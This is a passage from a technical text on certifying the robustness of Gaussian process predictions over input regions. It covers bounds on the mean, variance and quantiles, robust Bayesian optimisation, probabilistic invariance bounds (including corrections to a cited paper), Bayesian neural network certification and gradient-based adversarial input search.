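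where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It is 8% at x = 1 and 16% at x = 1.5, so the valve stays open at the first input and closes at the second. This rule is equivalent to closing the valve when the 90% quantile exceeds 1.5, so bounds on a quantile also certify an alarm. More uncertainty doesn't always trigger an alarm, though. When the mean is already above the limit, a larger s lowers the probability of exceeding it and can silence an alarm with a high threshold.

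For small regions near the data, the mean is often a good guide even for users who act on a quantile. With γ = 0.1 around x* = 1, the smallest δ is 0.035 for the mean and 0.038 for the 95% quantile. In general, the quantile changes by at most the change in the mean plus |z| times the change in s, so a modeller can check whether the second term is small enough to ignore.

### Variance in classification

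A two-class GP classifier with a probit link gives the probability of the first class as

π(x) = Φ(μ̄(x)/√(λ⁻² + σ̄²(x))),

where μ̄ and σ̄² now describe a latent function and λ sets the steepness of the link. With equal costs for both kinds of mistake, only the sign of μ̄ matters. If wrongly choosing the first class costs four times as much as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for π rises from one half to 0.8, and the variance matters too. With λ = 1 and a latent mean of 1, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.98 lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.76 and reverses the decision. The switch comes at a variance of 0.41.

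Patanè and colleagues bound π over a region by combining separate ranges for the latent mean and variance. The probability increases with the mean. It decreases with the variance if the mean is positive and increases with it if the mean is negative. The lower bound therefore uses the lowest mean, with the highest variance if that mean is positive and the lowest otherwise. If the mean lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the variance in [0.09, 0.98], the probability lies between 0.74 and 0.85. These bounds prove that the decision is robust at a threshold of one half but leave it undecided at 0.8. The same combinations give the bounds for a logistic link, although its probability has no closed form.

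The pressure alarm has the same form as the probit classifier, with μ̄ − 1.5 in place of the latent mean and σ² in place of λ⁻², so the classification bounds apply to it unchanged. The variance is relevant because of the decision rule, and the same rule can arise in both regression and classification.

### Bounding the variance over a region

Let r be the column of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and let M = (K + σ²I)⁻¹. The posterior variance is

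σ̄²(x) = k(x, x) − rᵀMr.

For a kernel that depends only on x − x′, the first term is constant, so maximizing the variance over T means minimizing rᵀMr, and vice versa. The mean is linear in r, so a line could be chosen separately for each training point. The variance needs a different approach because it contains products of kernel values.

For the upper bound, Patanè and colleagues use the fact that rᵀMr is a convex function of r, shaped like a bowl. The difficulty is that the vectors r produced by inputs in T form a curved set. Their Proposition 5 encloses this set in a larger one with flat sides. It treats x, the kernel values rᵢ and the quantities φᵢ = φ(x, xᵢ) as separate variables, linked by linear constraints:

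- rᵢ lies between the lines aᵢᴸ + bᵢᴸφᵢ and aᵢᵁ + bᵢᵁφᵢ that enclose the kernel.
- φᵢ is the sum of one term per coordinate.
- Each of those terms lies between two lines in that coordinate of x.

Every input in T satisfies these constraints, so the minimum of rᵀMr under the constraints is at most its minimum over T. Subtracting the constrained minimum from k(x, x) therefore gives an upper bound on the variance over T. The objective is a convex quadratic and the constraints are linear, so standard quadratic programming software finds this minimum reliably.

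The 2021 preprint has a sign error in the first of these constraints. It requires rᵢ + aᵢᴸ + bᵢᴸφᵢ ≤ 0, which can't hold when the kernel value and the lower line are both positive. The correct constraint is aᵢᴸ + bᵢᴸφᵢ − rᵢ ≤ 0.

In the two-observation model on T = [0.5, 1.5], the programme gives an upper bound of 0.295 on the posterior variance, and the true maximum is 0.288. A simpler argument gives a slightly tighter bound here. Extra observations never raise the posterior variance, so the variance given only some of the data is an upper bound on the variance given all of it. With only the observation at x = 1, the variance is 1 − k(x, 1)²/1.1, which is at most 0.292 on T. This bound becomes loose when many noisy observations jointly determine the function, because each one alone reduces the variance only a little.

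The lower bound is harder, because it requires the maximum of a bowl-shaped function. Such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Proposition 6 settles for a safe bound in three steps:

1. Rotate the coordinates along the eigenvectors of M, so that rᵀMr becomes a weighted sum of squares without cross terms.
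2. Find the smallest and largest value of each rotated coordinate. Each of these 2n problems has a linear objective and linear constraints, which makes it a linear programme.
3. Replace each square with the chord across its range, which lies above the square, and maximise the resulting linear function with one more linear programme.

With two observations, this takes five linear programmes and gives a lower bound of 0.036 on T, whose true minimum is 0.091. The chords cause only part of the gap. Even the exact maximum over the relaxed set would give only 0.053, because that set allows k(x, 1) = 1 and k(x, −1) = 0.325 together, although the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x = 0.5.

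Bounding the variance also takes much more computation than bounding the mean. For a model the size of the water-quality one, the lower bound would take 1,061 linear programmes per box, each with about 9,600 variables. Outputs that share a kernel and a noise variance also share a posterior variance, so this computation need not be repeated for each output. Both variance bounds converge to the true values as the boxes shrink, provided that U does, so branch and bound still works in principle.

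### A certificate for the quantile

Given bounds μ̄ᴸ and μ̄ᵁ on the mean and vᴸ and vᵁ on the posterior variance, every input in T satisfies, for z > 0,

μ̄ᴸ + z√(vᴸ + σ²) ≤ μ̄(x) + z s(x) ≤ μ̄ᵁ + z√(vᵁ + σ²).

For z < 0, the two variance bounds change places. The model is δ-robust for the quantile if both ends lie within δ of its value at x*. For the 95% quantile on T = [0.5, 1.5], where the value at x* is 1.615, the results are:

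| Ranges combined | Lower end | Upper end | Certified δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed bounds, one box | 1.183 | 1.967 | 0.432 |
| Exact ranges, one box | 1.297 | 1.949 | 0.334 |
| Exact ranges, eight boxes | 1.462 | 1.929 | 0.314 |
| None (true range of the quantile) | 1.550 | 1.894 | 0.279 |

The second row shows that the certificate is conservative even when both ranges are known exactly. Its lower end combines the mean at x = 0.5 with the standard deviation near x = 1, and no single input has both. Splitting T into smaller boxes reduces this error only in proportion to their width, because the mean and the standard deviation each vary across a box roughly in proportion to its width. The error of the lines for the mean shrinks with the square of the width. Certifying a quantile can therefore take many more boxes than certifying the mean, and each box takes more computation.

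A one-sided requirement takes less computation to check. If the operator only needs to know that no perturbation can raise the reserve by more than δ, the upper end is enough. It uses vᵁ, which comes from the convex programme, so the hard problem doesn't need to be solved. In the example, one box is sufficient to certify that the reserve can't rise by more than 0.352.

The kernel distance bounds the change in the quantile without any search. The predictive standard deviation changes by at most this distance, and the mean by at most ‖μ̄‖ₖ times it, so the quantile changes by at most (‖μ̄‖ₖ + |z|) times the kernel distance. For a shift of 0.5, this bound is 1.46, about five times the true value. That is too loose to be useful here, but the bound may be tight enough when the perturbation is tiny or the tolerance is generous.

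Each of these bounds concerns one measurement at one input. They don't give the probability that the function stays below some level throughout T, which depends on how its values at different inputs vary together.

### Choosing designs that tolerate perturbations

In robust design, the user chooses the input and the perturbation comes afterwards. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) gives the example of a production process whose recommended settings are rarely implemented exactly. The aim is to find the input with the best worst-case value,

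max over x of min f(x′), over all x′ within distance γ of x,

where f is unknown and each noisy measurement of it is expensive. The posterior mean would be a poor guide in this problem, because an unexplored region would look perfectly stable.

Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, therefore use an upper confidence bound u(x) = μ̄(x) + bσ̄(x) and a lower one l(x) = μ̄(x) − bσ̄(x). These have the same form as a quantile, with the posterior standard deviation in place of the predictive one. Their algorithm, StableOpt, repeats three steps:

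1. Choose the input x̃ whose worst-case upper bound, over all perturbations of size up to γ, is highest.
2. Find the perturbed input x̃′ within γ of x̃ where the lower bound is lowest.
3. Measure f at x̃′, not at x̃, and update the model.

The first step chooses the design optimistically, and the second chooses the perturbation pessimistically. Suppose f lies between l and u everywhere. The best achievable worst-case value is at most u(x̃′), because x̃ has the highest worst-case upper bound and x̃′ is one of its perturbations. The worst-case value of x̃ is at least l(x̃′). So x̃ falls short of the best design by at most u(x̃′) − l(x̃′) = 2bσ̄(x̃′). The algorithm measures f at x̃′, the point whose uncertainty limits this shortfall, so its guarantee improves as data arrive.

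Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if the kernel norm of f is at most a known constant, StableOpt finds a design within η of the best one with high probability. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs, this takes on the order of (1/η²)(log 1/η)^(2d) measurements, up to smaller factors. They also show that every algorithm needs at least on the order of (1/η²)(log 1/η)^(d/2) measurements, because f may contain narrow, hard-to-find valleys that an adversary can exploit.

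One of the functions used to test StableOpt is a polynomial in two inputs with a maximum of 20.82. A perturbation of length 0.5 from that peak can lower the value to −22.34, whereas the most robust design has a worst-case value of −4.33. Over 100 repetitions with 100 measurements each, StableOpt did clearly better than the alternatives, which in later rounds tended to report points near the peak. One alternative chose each design x̃ by the same optimistic rule but measured at x̃ itself, so the choice of where to measure seems to matter.

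The experiments don't quite test the theorem, because Bogunovic and colleagues set b = 2 throughout instead of using the value the proof requires, which is far too cautious in practice. They also searched a grid of 10,000 points for this function and suggest approximate local search for continuous inputs. If such a search misses the worst perturbation, the argument above fails. Bounds over a region could avoid this problem in the pessimistic step, which requires only the convex programme because it needs a lower bound on the mean and an upper bound on the variance.

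*Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) extends this approach to measurements taken in batches, discarding designs that their confidence bounds rule out. Its regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, is close to the best possible even though the number of batches grows extremely slowly with the number of measurements. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) extends the approach to random perturbations and maximises a low quantile of the resulting performance. As the quantile level approaches zero, the method becomes more cautious and its rule selects the same measurements as StableOpt, which designs for the worst case.

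StableOpt requires γ to be specified in advance. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) replaces γ with a target value τ that the user considers good enough. Of its two algorithms, AdveRS-2 looks for the design that tolerates the largest perturbation while its value stays above τ, and AdveRS-1 looks for the design whose value falls below τ most slowly as the perturbation grows. Both use the upper confidence bound in place of the unknown function.

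AdveRS-2's total shortfall below τ is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but only if some design can withstand every perturbation the adversary uses. AdveRS-1 doesn't need this condition, but its bound on the shortfall includes an extra term, the kernel norm limit times the total size of the perturbations. This term comes from applying the kernel norm bound to f. Saday and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in general. They measure perturbations by kernel distance in the theorem but by Euclidean distance in the experiments.

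On a variant of the polynomial, StableOpt kept missing the target when its assumed radius was half or four times the true one, while AdveRS-2 eventually met it. Results were more mixed on a simulated insulin-dosing task, where the perturbation was an error in the reported carbohydrate intake of a meal, with a standard deviation of roughly two slices of bread. StableOpt did best when its radius matched that standard deviation, and both new algorithms beat it when the radius was wrong. None of the algorithms reduced its average shortfall towards zero. The main practical argument for this approach is still that a clinician may find a target blood glucose level easier to specify than a radius.

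*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) has the same objective as AdveRS-2 but assumes that the inputs are accurate during the experiments and vary only after deployment, like a recipe tested by professionals and then used at home. The method draws functions from the posterior, finds the most robust design for each, and chooses measurements where the result should be most informative about that design and its radius. It doesn't use confidence bounds to select them. The measurements tend to fall near the boundary where f crosses the target, often with none near the final design.

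With 20 measurements per input dimension, the method of Kinnunen and colleagues had the lowest or joint lowest average error in most of ten comparisons. AdveRS-2 was better on the Branin test function, where its error in the radius for the lower target was 0.09, against 0.14 for their method. The two robust baselines had the advantage of being given the true optimal radius, but Kinnunen and colleagues also added random perturbations to the baselines' measurements, which may explain part of the difference. Their method has no convergence guarantee, and ordinary optimisation is more efficient when the target is close to the maximum of f.

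The same reasoning applies when the user chooses among a few actions. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) considers a doctor choosing a treatment for a patient whose readings may be wrong by a limited amount. The method scores each treatment by its worst predicted outcome over the possible readings and computes the posterior probability that each one has the best score. It requests the past patient's outcome that should most reduce the uncertainty about the best treatment. Two treatments can have the same expected outcome but different probabilities of being the robust choice, so the posterior mean isn't enough to make this decision either.

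In a synthetic test with three treatments, this method gave better average and worst-case outcomes under perturbation than five alternatives. The method designed for unperturbed readings was more accurate on such readings, but it changed its recommendations more often as data arrived and did much worse under perturbation. Harikumar and colleagues measured the worst case over 5,000 sampled perturbations, so the true worst case may be worse. On data from osteoarthritis patients, their method lost its advantage when the assumed perturbation was very large, because it then guarded against readings that no real patient would have.

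## The probability that the function itself stays close

The mean, variance and quantiles each summarise the posterior at one input at a time. The posterior mean averages over many candidates for the unknown function f, so it can be nearly flat where most of them are steep. Cardelli and colleagues therefore asked the stronger question of how probable it is that a function drawn from the posterior moves by more than δ somewhere in T.

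This probability matters when the perturbation changes the actual input, as when someone heats the tank instead of tampering with the thermometer, or when an engineer can't hold a machine setting exactly. The outcome then changes from f(x*) to f(x), and the posterior mean is only a best estimate of each value.

### Safety and invariance

For a single output, Cardelli and colleagues define two probabilities of failure:

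φ₁ = P(f(x*) − f(x) > δ for some x in T | data),

φ₂ = P(|f(x*) − f(x)| > δ for some x in T | data).

A model has probabilistic safety with probability 1 − ε if φ₁ ≤ ε. Only a fall in the function's value counts as a failure here, which suits a quantity such as the strength of a material. The model has probabilistic invariance with probability 1 − ε if φ₂ ≤ ε, where a rise also counts as a failure. Invariance is stricter because φ₁ is never larger than φ₂.

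The question is hard because the condition "for some x in T" is inside the probability. Cardelli and colleagues illustrate this with ten inputs whose outputs are independent, each staying below a threshold with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten stay below it is 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197. A user who checked each input separately would find 85% confidence at every one, even though the probability of at least one failure is about 0.80.

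Independence is an extreme case. If the ten outputs were perfectly correlated, they would all stay below the threshold with probability 0.85. A GP with a smooth kernel usually lies between these extremes because its values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, but the pointwise probabilities alone don't determine where.

### The variance of a difference

At one input x, the change f(x*) − f(x) is Gaussian. Its mean is μ̄(x*) − μ̄(x), and its variance is

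σ̄²(x*) + σ̄²(x) − 2c(x*, x),

where c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x′) is the posterior covariance. The last term is essential. Between x* = 1 and x = 1.01 in the two-observation model, the two variances add up to 0.18, but the change has a standard deviation of only 0.01, because the function takes almost the same value at both inputs.

For the ends of T = [0.5, 1.5] the results are as follows.

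| Input x | Change in the mean from x* = 1 | Sum of the two variances | Variance of f(x*) − f(x) | Probability of a change above 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.318 | 0.340 | 0.184 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | −0.027 | 0.379 | 0.217 | 0.49 |

The straight-line certificate bounds the change in the posterior mean by 0.32 everywhere in T. A sampled function changes by more than 0.32 at x = 1.5 with probability 0.49, although the mean hardly changes there. The probability that it changes by more than 0.32 at one or both ends of T is 0.76, so φ₂ is at least 0.76 for δ = 0.32.

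When δ equals the largest change in the mean, the failure probability must be above one half. At the input where the mean changes most, the change in f is Gaussian and centred on the change in the mean, so it is larger than δ at least half the time, provided its variance is positive. By the same argument, if a GP is invariant for some δ with probability above one half, its posterior mean must be δ-robust for the same δ, so invariance of the function at that probability is a stronger requirement than robustness of the mean.

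The observation at x = 1 determines the function's height there fairly well but gives little information about its slope. The slope's standard deviation is 1 under the prior and 0.966 given the data. The mean slope at x = 1 is 0.281, so a sampled function has a 39% chance of sloping downwards there. Shrinking T doesn't help, because the change in the mean and the change in a sampled function shrink together. As γ approaches 0, the probability that a sampled function moves further than the mean approaches 0.78.

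More data helps if it is in the right place. For example, a third observation at x = 1.5, with the same noise, would reduce the variance of the function's change between x = 1 and x = 1.5 from 0.217 to 0.106.

Far from the data, the two definitions of robustness give opposite results. At x* = 6, the posterior mean is almost constant, so the input is extremely robust under the mean-based definition. But a sampled function changes by more than 0.32 between 6 and 6.5 with probability 0.51. Under probabilistic invariance, an input therefore doesn't count as robust just because the model has little information there, as it can under the mean-based definition.

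### Bounding the probability over a whole region

No formula gives φ₁ exactly for a general GP. Cardelli and colleagues bound it from above in three steps. For the first, write f as the posterior mean plus a zero-mean Gaussian process g. Let Δ be the largest fall in the mean over T. If f falls by more than δ, then g must fall by more than δ − Δ, so

φ₁ ≤ P(g(x*) − g(x) > δ − Δ for some x in T).

The second step bounds the expected value of the largest fall in g. Define the distance ρ(x, x′) between two inputs as the standard deviation of g(x) − g(x′), and let N(z) be the smallest number of balls of radius z, in this distance, that cover T. Dudley's entropy integral gives

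expected largest fall ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz.

The largest of N independent standard Gaussian variables is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly with N. A Gaussian process has infinitely many values, but its values at points within a small ball are nearly equal. Dudley's method is to count the balls needed to cover the domain at every radius and add up the contributions. The constant 12 in the resulting inequality is standard, and *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* gives the same constant in a 2026 version.

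Cardelli and colleagues bound the number of balls by N(z) ≤ (1 + √d LD/z)ᵈ, assuming that T is a d-dimensional cube of side D and that ρ is at most L times the ordinary distance. They take L from the kernel distance, which is never smaller than ρ. For a squared exponential kernel with prior variance s² and length-scale ℓ, this gives L = s/ℓ.

The third step applies the Borell–TIS (Tsirelson–Ibragimov–Sudakov) inequality. For a zero-mean Gaussian process with a finite expected maximum, the probability that the maximum exceeds its expectation by r or more is at most exp(−r²/2ξ), where ξ is the largest variance at any single input. In this step, ξ is the largest variance of f(x*) − f(x) over T. The maximum has an upper tail about as thin as that of one Gaussian variable, however many inputs T contains.

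Let E be the bound on the expected fall from the second step, and let

η = δ − Δ − E.

If η > 0, then φ₁ ≤ exp(−η²/2ξ). If η ≤ 0, the theorem gives no information.

As *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) explains, Borell–TIS describes how quickly the probability falls once the threshold is high enough, and Dudley's integral determines how high the threshold must be.

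For invariance with n outputs, Cardelli and colleagues measure the change by adding the absolute changes in all outputs. If this sum exceeds some amount, at least one output must change by more than 1/n of that amount. They therefore subtract the largest total change in the means from δ, divide the remainder equally among the outputs and apply the one-sided bound to each. They then add the results and double the sum, because each output can rise or fall. Because the remainder is divided, more outputs require a larger δ. With 14 outputs, as in the water-quality model, δ must exceed the largest total change in the means by more than 14 times E, if E is the same for every output.

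The straight-line bounds described earlier give Δ. A convex quadratic programme like the one for the posterior variance, with the kernel value between x and x* as an extra variable, gives an upper bound on ξ.

### How large the tolerance has to be

For the two-observation model, L = 1 and D = 1, and the largest distance ρ between two inputs in T is 0.845. The entropy term E is then 7.1. Since Δ = 0.318, η is positive only when δ exceeds E + Δ, which is about 7.4. A change of that size between the inputs 1 and 1.5 would be about 16 standard deviations. The theorem therefore gives no information about tolerances of 0.32 or 1, or any other tolerance a user of this model might choose.

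The same problem arises in every model. Let R be the largest distance ρ between two inputs in T. Since √d LD is at least R, the entropy term is at least 8.1√d R. The theorem gives a bound below 1 only when η is positive, and a failure at any single input is then already more than an eight-standard-deviation event, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

The paper contains errors that matter to anyone who implements the bound. The appendix omits the minus sign from the exponent in its statement of the Borell–TIS inequality, although the main theorem includes it. The entropy integral runs up to R in the appendix but only to R/2 in the theorem. The constant 12 is for the integral up to R, because one ball of radius R/2 may not cover T. In the example, integrating up to R instead of R/2 raises E from 7.1 to 12.1.

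The remaining slip could make a computed bound invalid. Cardelli and colleagues bound R by 2ξ, but ξ is a variance and R is a standard deviation, so the correct bound is 2√ξ. In the example, 2ξ = 0.43 is about half the true value of R, while 2√ξ = 0.93 is above it.

A better bound on the expected fall for the squared exponential kernel comes from comparing g with a random straight line whose slope is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s/ℓ. The line's change between two inputs has a standard deviation of s/ℓ times the distance between them, which is at least ρ. By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, if the differences of one zero-mean Gaussian process always have at least as much variance as those of another, its expected maximum is at least as large. Over an interval that extends γ on each side of x*, the line's largest fall is γ times the absolute value of its slope, so the expected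 fall in g is at most 0.80γs/ℓ.

In the example this bound is 0.40, about one eighteenth of the entropy term. It is close to the true value, since the expected largest fall over just the three inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is already 0.35. The next table compares the tolerances for which each method proves 95% safety.

| Method | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|
| Minimum possible, from x = 0.5 alone | 1.02 |
| Borell–TIS with the random line | 1.86 |
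| Borell–TIS with Dudley's integral up to R/2 | 8.58 |
| Borell–TIS with Dudley's integral up to R | 13.5 |

So most of the looseness comes from Dudley's integral, because Borell–TIS adds only 1.14 to the tolerance in each of the last three rows. Replacing the posterior distance with a simpler, larger one is standard, and *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (2026) does this in its conditional version of the two inequalities.

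With several inputs, the random line becomes a random plane and the bound becomes 0.80 times the sum of γs/ℓ over the coordinates. For 16 inputs that can each move by a tenth of a length-scale, with s = 1, the bound is 1.28. The possible change in f also grows with dimension when the data give little information about the slopes, because an adversary can move every coordinate in whichever direction lowers f.

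### The experiment with 128 samples

Cardelli and colleagues tested their bounds on a regression problem with two inputs. They generated 128 training points with outputs from a noisy quadratic polynomial, then fitted a GP with a squared exponential kernel, choosing its parameters by maximum likelihood. They compared two test points, each at the centre of a square with sides of length 0.2.

The first test point was the origin, a saddle point of the posterior mean, where the mean and the variance are both nearly flat. The second was (3, 3), where the mean changes quickly and the variance is high. For tolerances between 0 and 0.2, the upper bounds on both φ₁ and φ₂ were consistently larger at (3, 3) than at the origin. The bound on φ₁ was always below the bound on φ₂, as expected.

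For comparison, Cardelli and colleagues drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each one on an evenly spaced 45-by-45 grid around the test point. The share of functions that moved by more than δ estimates the failure probability. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only be too low, because a function may also move by more than δ between grid points. The gap between the bounds and these estimates was smaller at the origin than at (3, 3). They attribute the difference to the higher variance at (3, 3) and to the approximations in the constants.

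The experiment supports the ranking of the two points better than it supports the bounds' numerical values. With two inputs, the entropy term is at least 11.5R. For the theorem to give a bound below 1 at δ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the change between any two points in the square must therefore be below 0.018. A posterior fitted to 128 points on a smooth surface may be that certain, but the entropy term then depends heavily on which formula for R is used. If √ξ were 0.05 and L were 1, the correct formula would give an entropy term of 1.4, while the misprinted one would give 0.10. Cardelli and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check which formula it uses before relying on the curves.

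Cardelli and colleagues called the bounds "tight" in the preprint's abstract but dropped the word from the published abstract. The arithmetic above supports the change.

Sampling is simple and informative with two inputs, but for the 16 inputs of the water-quality model, a grid with 45 points per side would have about 3 × 10²⁶ points. An analytic bound would be most useful with many inputs, where the entropy term is also largest.

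### Using posterior samples to set the margin

A later method from control engineering shows how much sampling can help. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a machine with unknown dynamics. They place a GP prior on the dynamics and look for starting states from which a controller can keep the machine safe. At every combination of state and control, they construct an ellipsoid around the posterior mean, with size β times the posterior uncertainty. If the true dynamics lie inside all the ellipsoids, every state the method declares safe is safe.

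Oh and colleagues' problem has the same structure as probabilistic invariance, because one failure anywhere breaks the guarantee. Let M be the largest distance of f from its posterior mean over the domain, measured in posterior standard deviations. The guarantee holds if β is at least M. They give two ways of choosing β so that β ≥ M with probability 1 − ε.

One way to choose β is to use the Borell–TIS inequality and set β to the expected value of M plus √(2 ln(1/ε)). The other is to draw S functions from the posterior, compute M for each on a grid, and set β to the kth smallest value, where k is (S + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Given the data, the true function is one more draw from the posterior, so its M is equally likely to take any place in the ranking and exceeds β with probability at most ε.

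In the first test, Oh and colleagues drew the true dynamics from the GP prior, so the model was correct. They used 100 noise-free observations and a grid of 15,129 combinations of state and control.

| Target probability | β from Borell–TIS | Probability reached | β from samples | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.48 | 0.997 | 4.26 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 6.45 | 1.000 | 4.73 | 0.900 |
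| 0.99 | 7.33 | 1.000 | 5.32 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 8.02 | 1.000 | 5.63 | 0.999 |

Even without Dudley's integral, Borell–TIS is very cautious, because it allows for fluctuations in M with a standard deviation of 1, when the actual standard deviation was 0.32. As a result, for a target of 0.9, the method recovered 63.0% of the truly safe states with the Borell–TIS value and 74.6% with the sampled value.

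The table also shows the same effect as the ten-point example. With two outputs, an ellipsoid with β = 2.15 contains the true value at one chosen grid point with probability 0.9. For the ellipsoids at all 15,129 points to contain their true values together with the same probability, β must be 4.73, more than twice as large.

A user can apply the sampling rule directly to invariance by drawing 999 functions from the posterior, finding each function's largest change from its value at x* over a grid in T, and taking the 950th smallest of these changes as δ. If the model is right, the true function changes by at most δ on the grid with probability at least 0.95.

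The guarantee from samples doesn't cover the space between grid points. Borell–TIS applies in theory to the whole continuous domain, but Oh and colleagues estimated the expected value of M on the grid, where it can't exceed the expected value over the continuous domain. The values of β they computed are therefore proven to hold at most on the grid. The difference should be small for a smooth kernel and a fine grid, but a certificate would have to include a bound on it.

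### Attacks on one input at a time

Some work on attack probabilities does not search over a region. Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, use GP regression as a classifier. The training outputs are +1 and −1, and the predicted label is the sign of a value drawn from the predictive distribution at the input. They bound the probability that a perturbed copy of a training input gets the wrong label.

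The bound uses only the original training point x₁ and x₂, the closest point to it under the kernel that has the opposite label. With these two points alone, the mean μ̄ and variance σ̄² at the perturbed input have simple formulas, and the probability of a wrong label is Φ(−μ̄/σ̄). The remaining training points can only reduce the variance, which lowers this probability when the mean is positive. They could also move the mean, so Maeshima and Otsuka assume that this shift is at most some ε.

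The two-observation model without noise is of this type. If an adversary moves the input from 1 to 0.5, the mean is 0.645 and the variance is 0.178, so the classifier returns the wrong label with probability 6.3%.

The pointwise probability is the probability of failure at one input. It is the relevant probability if the classifier draws a new value for every query, because an adversary with a single attempt can then do no better than choose the input where it is highest. If f is one fixed function and the adversary can search it, an attack succeeds whenever f is negative anywhere in T. This is at least as likely as failure at any single input in T, and usually more likely. The definitions of Cardelli and colleagues cover this second case.

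Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on pairs of classes of ImageNet photographs, with 500 images per class and 150,528 inputs per image. They moved each image a Euclidean distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class, which was about 90 away on average. With ε set to zero, the bound held for 98.98% to 99.99% of the points, depending on the kernel's parameters. The result is an accurate approximation but not a certificate, because ε = 0 is not a proven value and the bound sometimes fails with it.

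### The same distinction for Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, so it also defines a distribution over functions. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties of these networks. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every input in T to an output in a safe set. Decision robustness requires the model's decision to stay in the safe set for every input in T. For regression under squared loss, that decision is the average output over the posterior, as it is for a GP.

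If the safe set contains the outputs within δ of a fixed target, these are closely related to probabilistic invariance and δ-robustness. They differ because invariance measures each function's change from its own value at x*, not its distance from the target. A function that is 0.5 above the target throughout T is invariant, but its outputs are outside the safe set if δ = 0.3.

Wicker and colleagues use interval arithmetic instead of inequalities for Gaussian processes. They draw a set of weights from the posterior, put a small box around it and bound the output for all inputs in T and all weights in the box at once. If the bounds lie inside the safe set, every network in that box is safe. The total posterior probability of non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound in the same way.

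For decision robustness, they average the worst output in each box, weighted by the box's probability, and assume the worst possible output for the weights that no box covers. This works well for classification, since a class probability always lies between 0 and 1. A regression output has no such limits, so either the user must know its range or the boxes must cover the whole posterior. The boxes can cover the whole posterior if it consists of finitely many sampled networks.

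In their classification tests, the results depended strongly on the model. For an aircraft collision-avoidance task, they used a network of 125 hidden neurons trained with a method that encourages robustness, and a single box was enough to prove a probabilistic robustness of about 0.8. For chest X-rays, the lower bounds on decision robustness remained informative at a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels but fell sharply as the resolution increased.

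In a GP, invariance with probability above one half implies a δ-robust mean. This implication fails for neural networks because their outputs are not Gaussian. Suppose the outputs of 95% of the networks don't change over T, and those of the other 5% change by 100. The average output changes by 5, so the decision violates a tolerance of 1 although 95% of the networks satisfy it. A user therefore has to check both properties for these models.

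### What depends on the model being right

The certificate for the posterior mean is about a function the user has computed, so it holds whether or not the GP models the unknown function well. The posterior probabilities φ₁ and φ₂ describe the unknown function only if the kernel, the noise variance and the Gaussian assumptions are right.

Suppose both the prior variance and the noise variance in the two-observation model are divided by four. The weights adjust so that the posterior mean is the same at every input, so the mean's certificate doesn't change. But every posterior standard deviation is halved, and the probability that f changes by more than 0.32 between 1 and 1.5 drops from 0.49 to 0.17. A modeller who assumes less variation therefore gets a lower probability of a large change from the same data and the same predictions.

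The computed probability is especially sensitive to the assumed slopes. In the original model, the slope at x = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.966, nearly all of which comes from the ratio s/ℓ in the prior. If the true length-scale were 0.3 instead of 1, functions would typically be more than three times as steep, and the computed probability of a large change over a small region would be far too low. Tuning by marginal likelihood chooses s and ℓ from the data, but the bounds then treat these values as exact. With few observations, the uncertainty about ℓ can matter more than anything in the posterior.

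Some evidence suggests that moderate errors in the model are tolerable. In a second test, Oh and colleagues used random polynomial dynamics, which don't follow their GP prior, and fitted the kernel to 50 observations. With a target probability of 0.9, the true dynamics stayed inside the ellipsoids at every point checked for all three kernels they tried. However, the method recovered 92.4% of the safe states with a squared exponential kernel but only 57.0% with a rougher Matérn kernel. The test also covered a single system, and they checked only 10,000 of the 100 million grid points, so the theorem's conditions didn't hold for the whole grid.

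A modeller can test the assumption on which invariance depends most directly. For pairs of held-out measurements at nearby inputs, the modeller subtracts the predicted change from the observed one and divides by the model's standard deviation for that difference, including noise. If the results often exceed 2 in absolute value, the model underestimates how much the function varies over short distances, and its values of φ₁ and φ₂ are too low. The test uses pairs because a model can be well calibrated at single inputs and still be wrong about differences. The most useful pairs are about as far apart as x* and the edge of T.

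## Attacks and measured robustness

An adversary needs only a single input in T with a harmful prediction, not bounds over the whole of T, and can use the formula for the posterior mean to search for one efficiently.

### Following the gradient of the mean

For a squared exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, the gradient of the posterior mean is

∇μ̄(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)/ℓ².

The gradient of the posterior mean points in the direction in which the mean rises fastest. It is a sum of vectors, one for each training input, which point towards the input if its weight tᵢ is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. Computing this sum takes little more work than making predictions.

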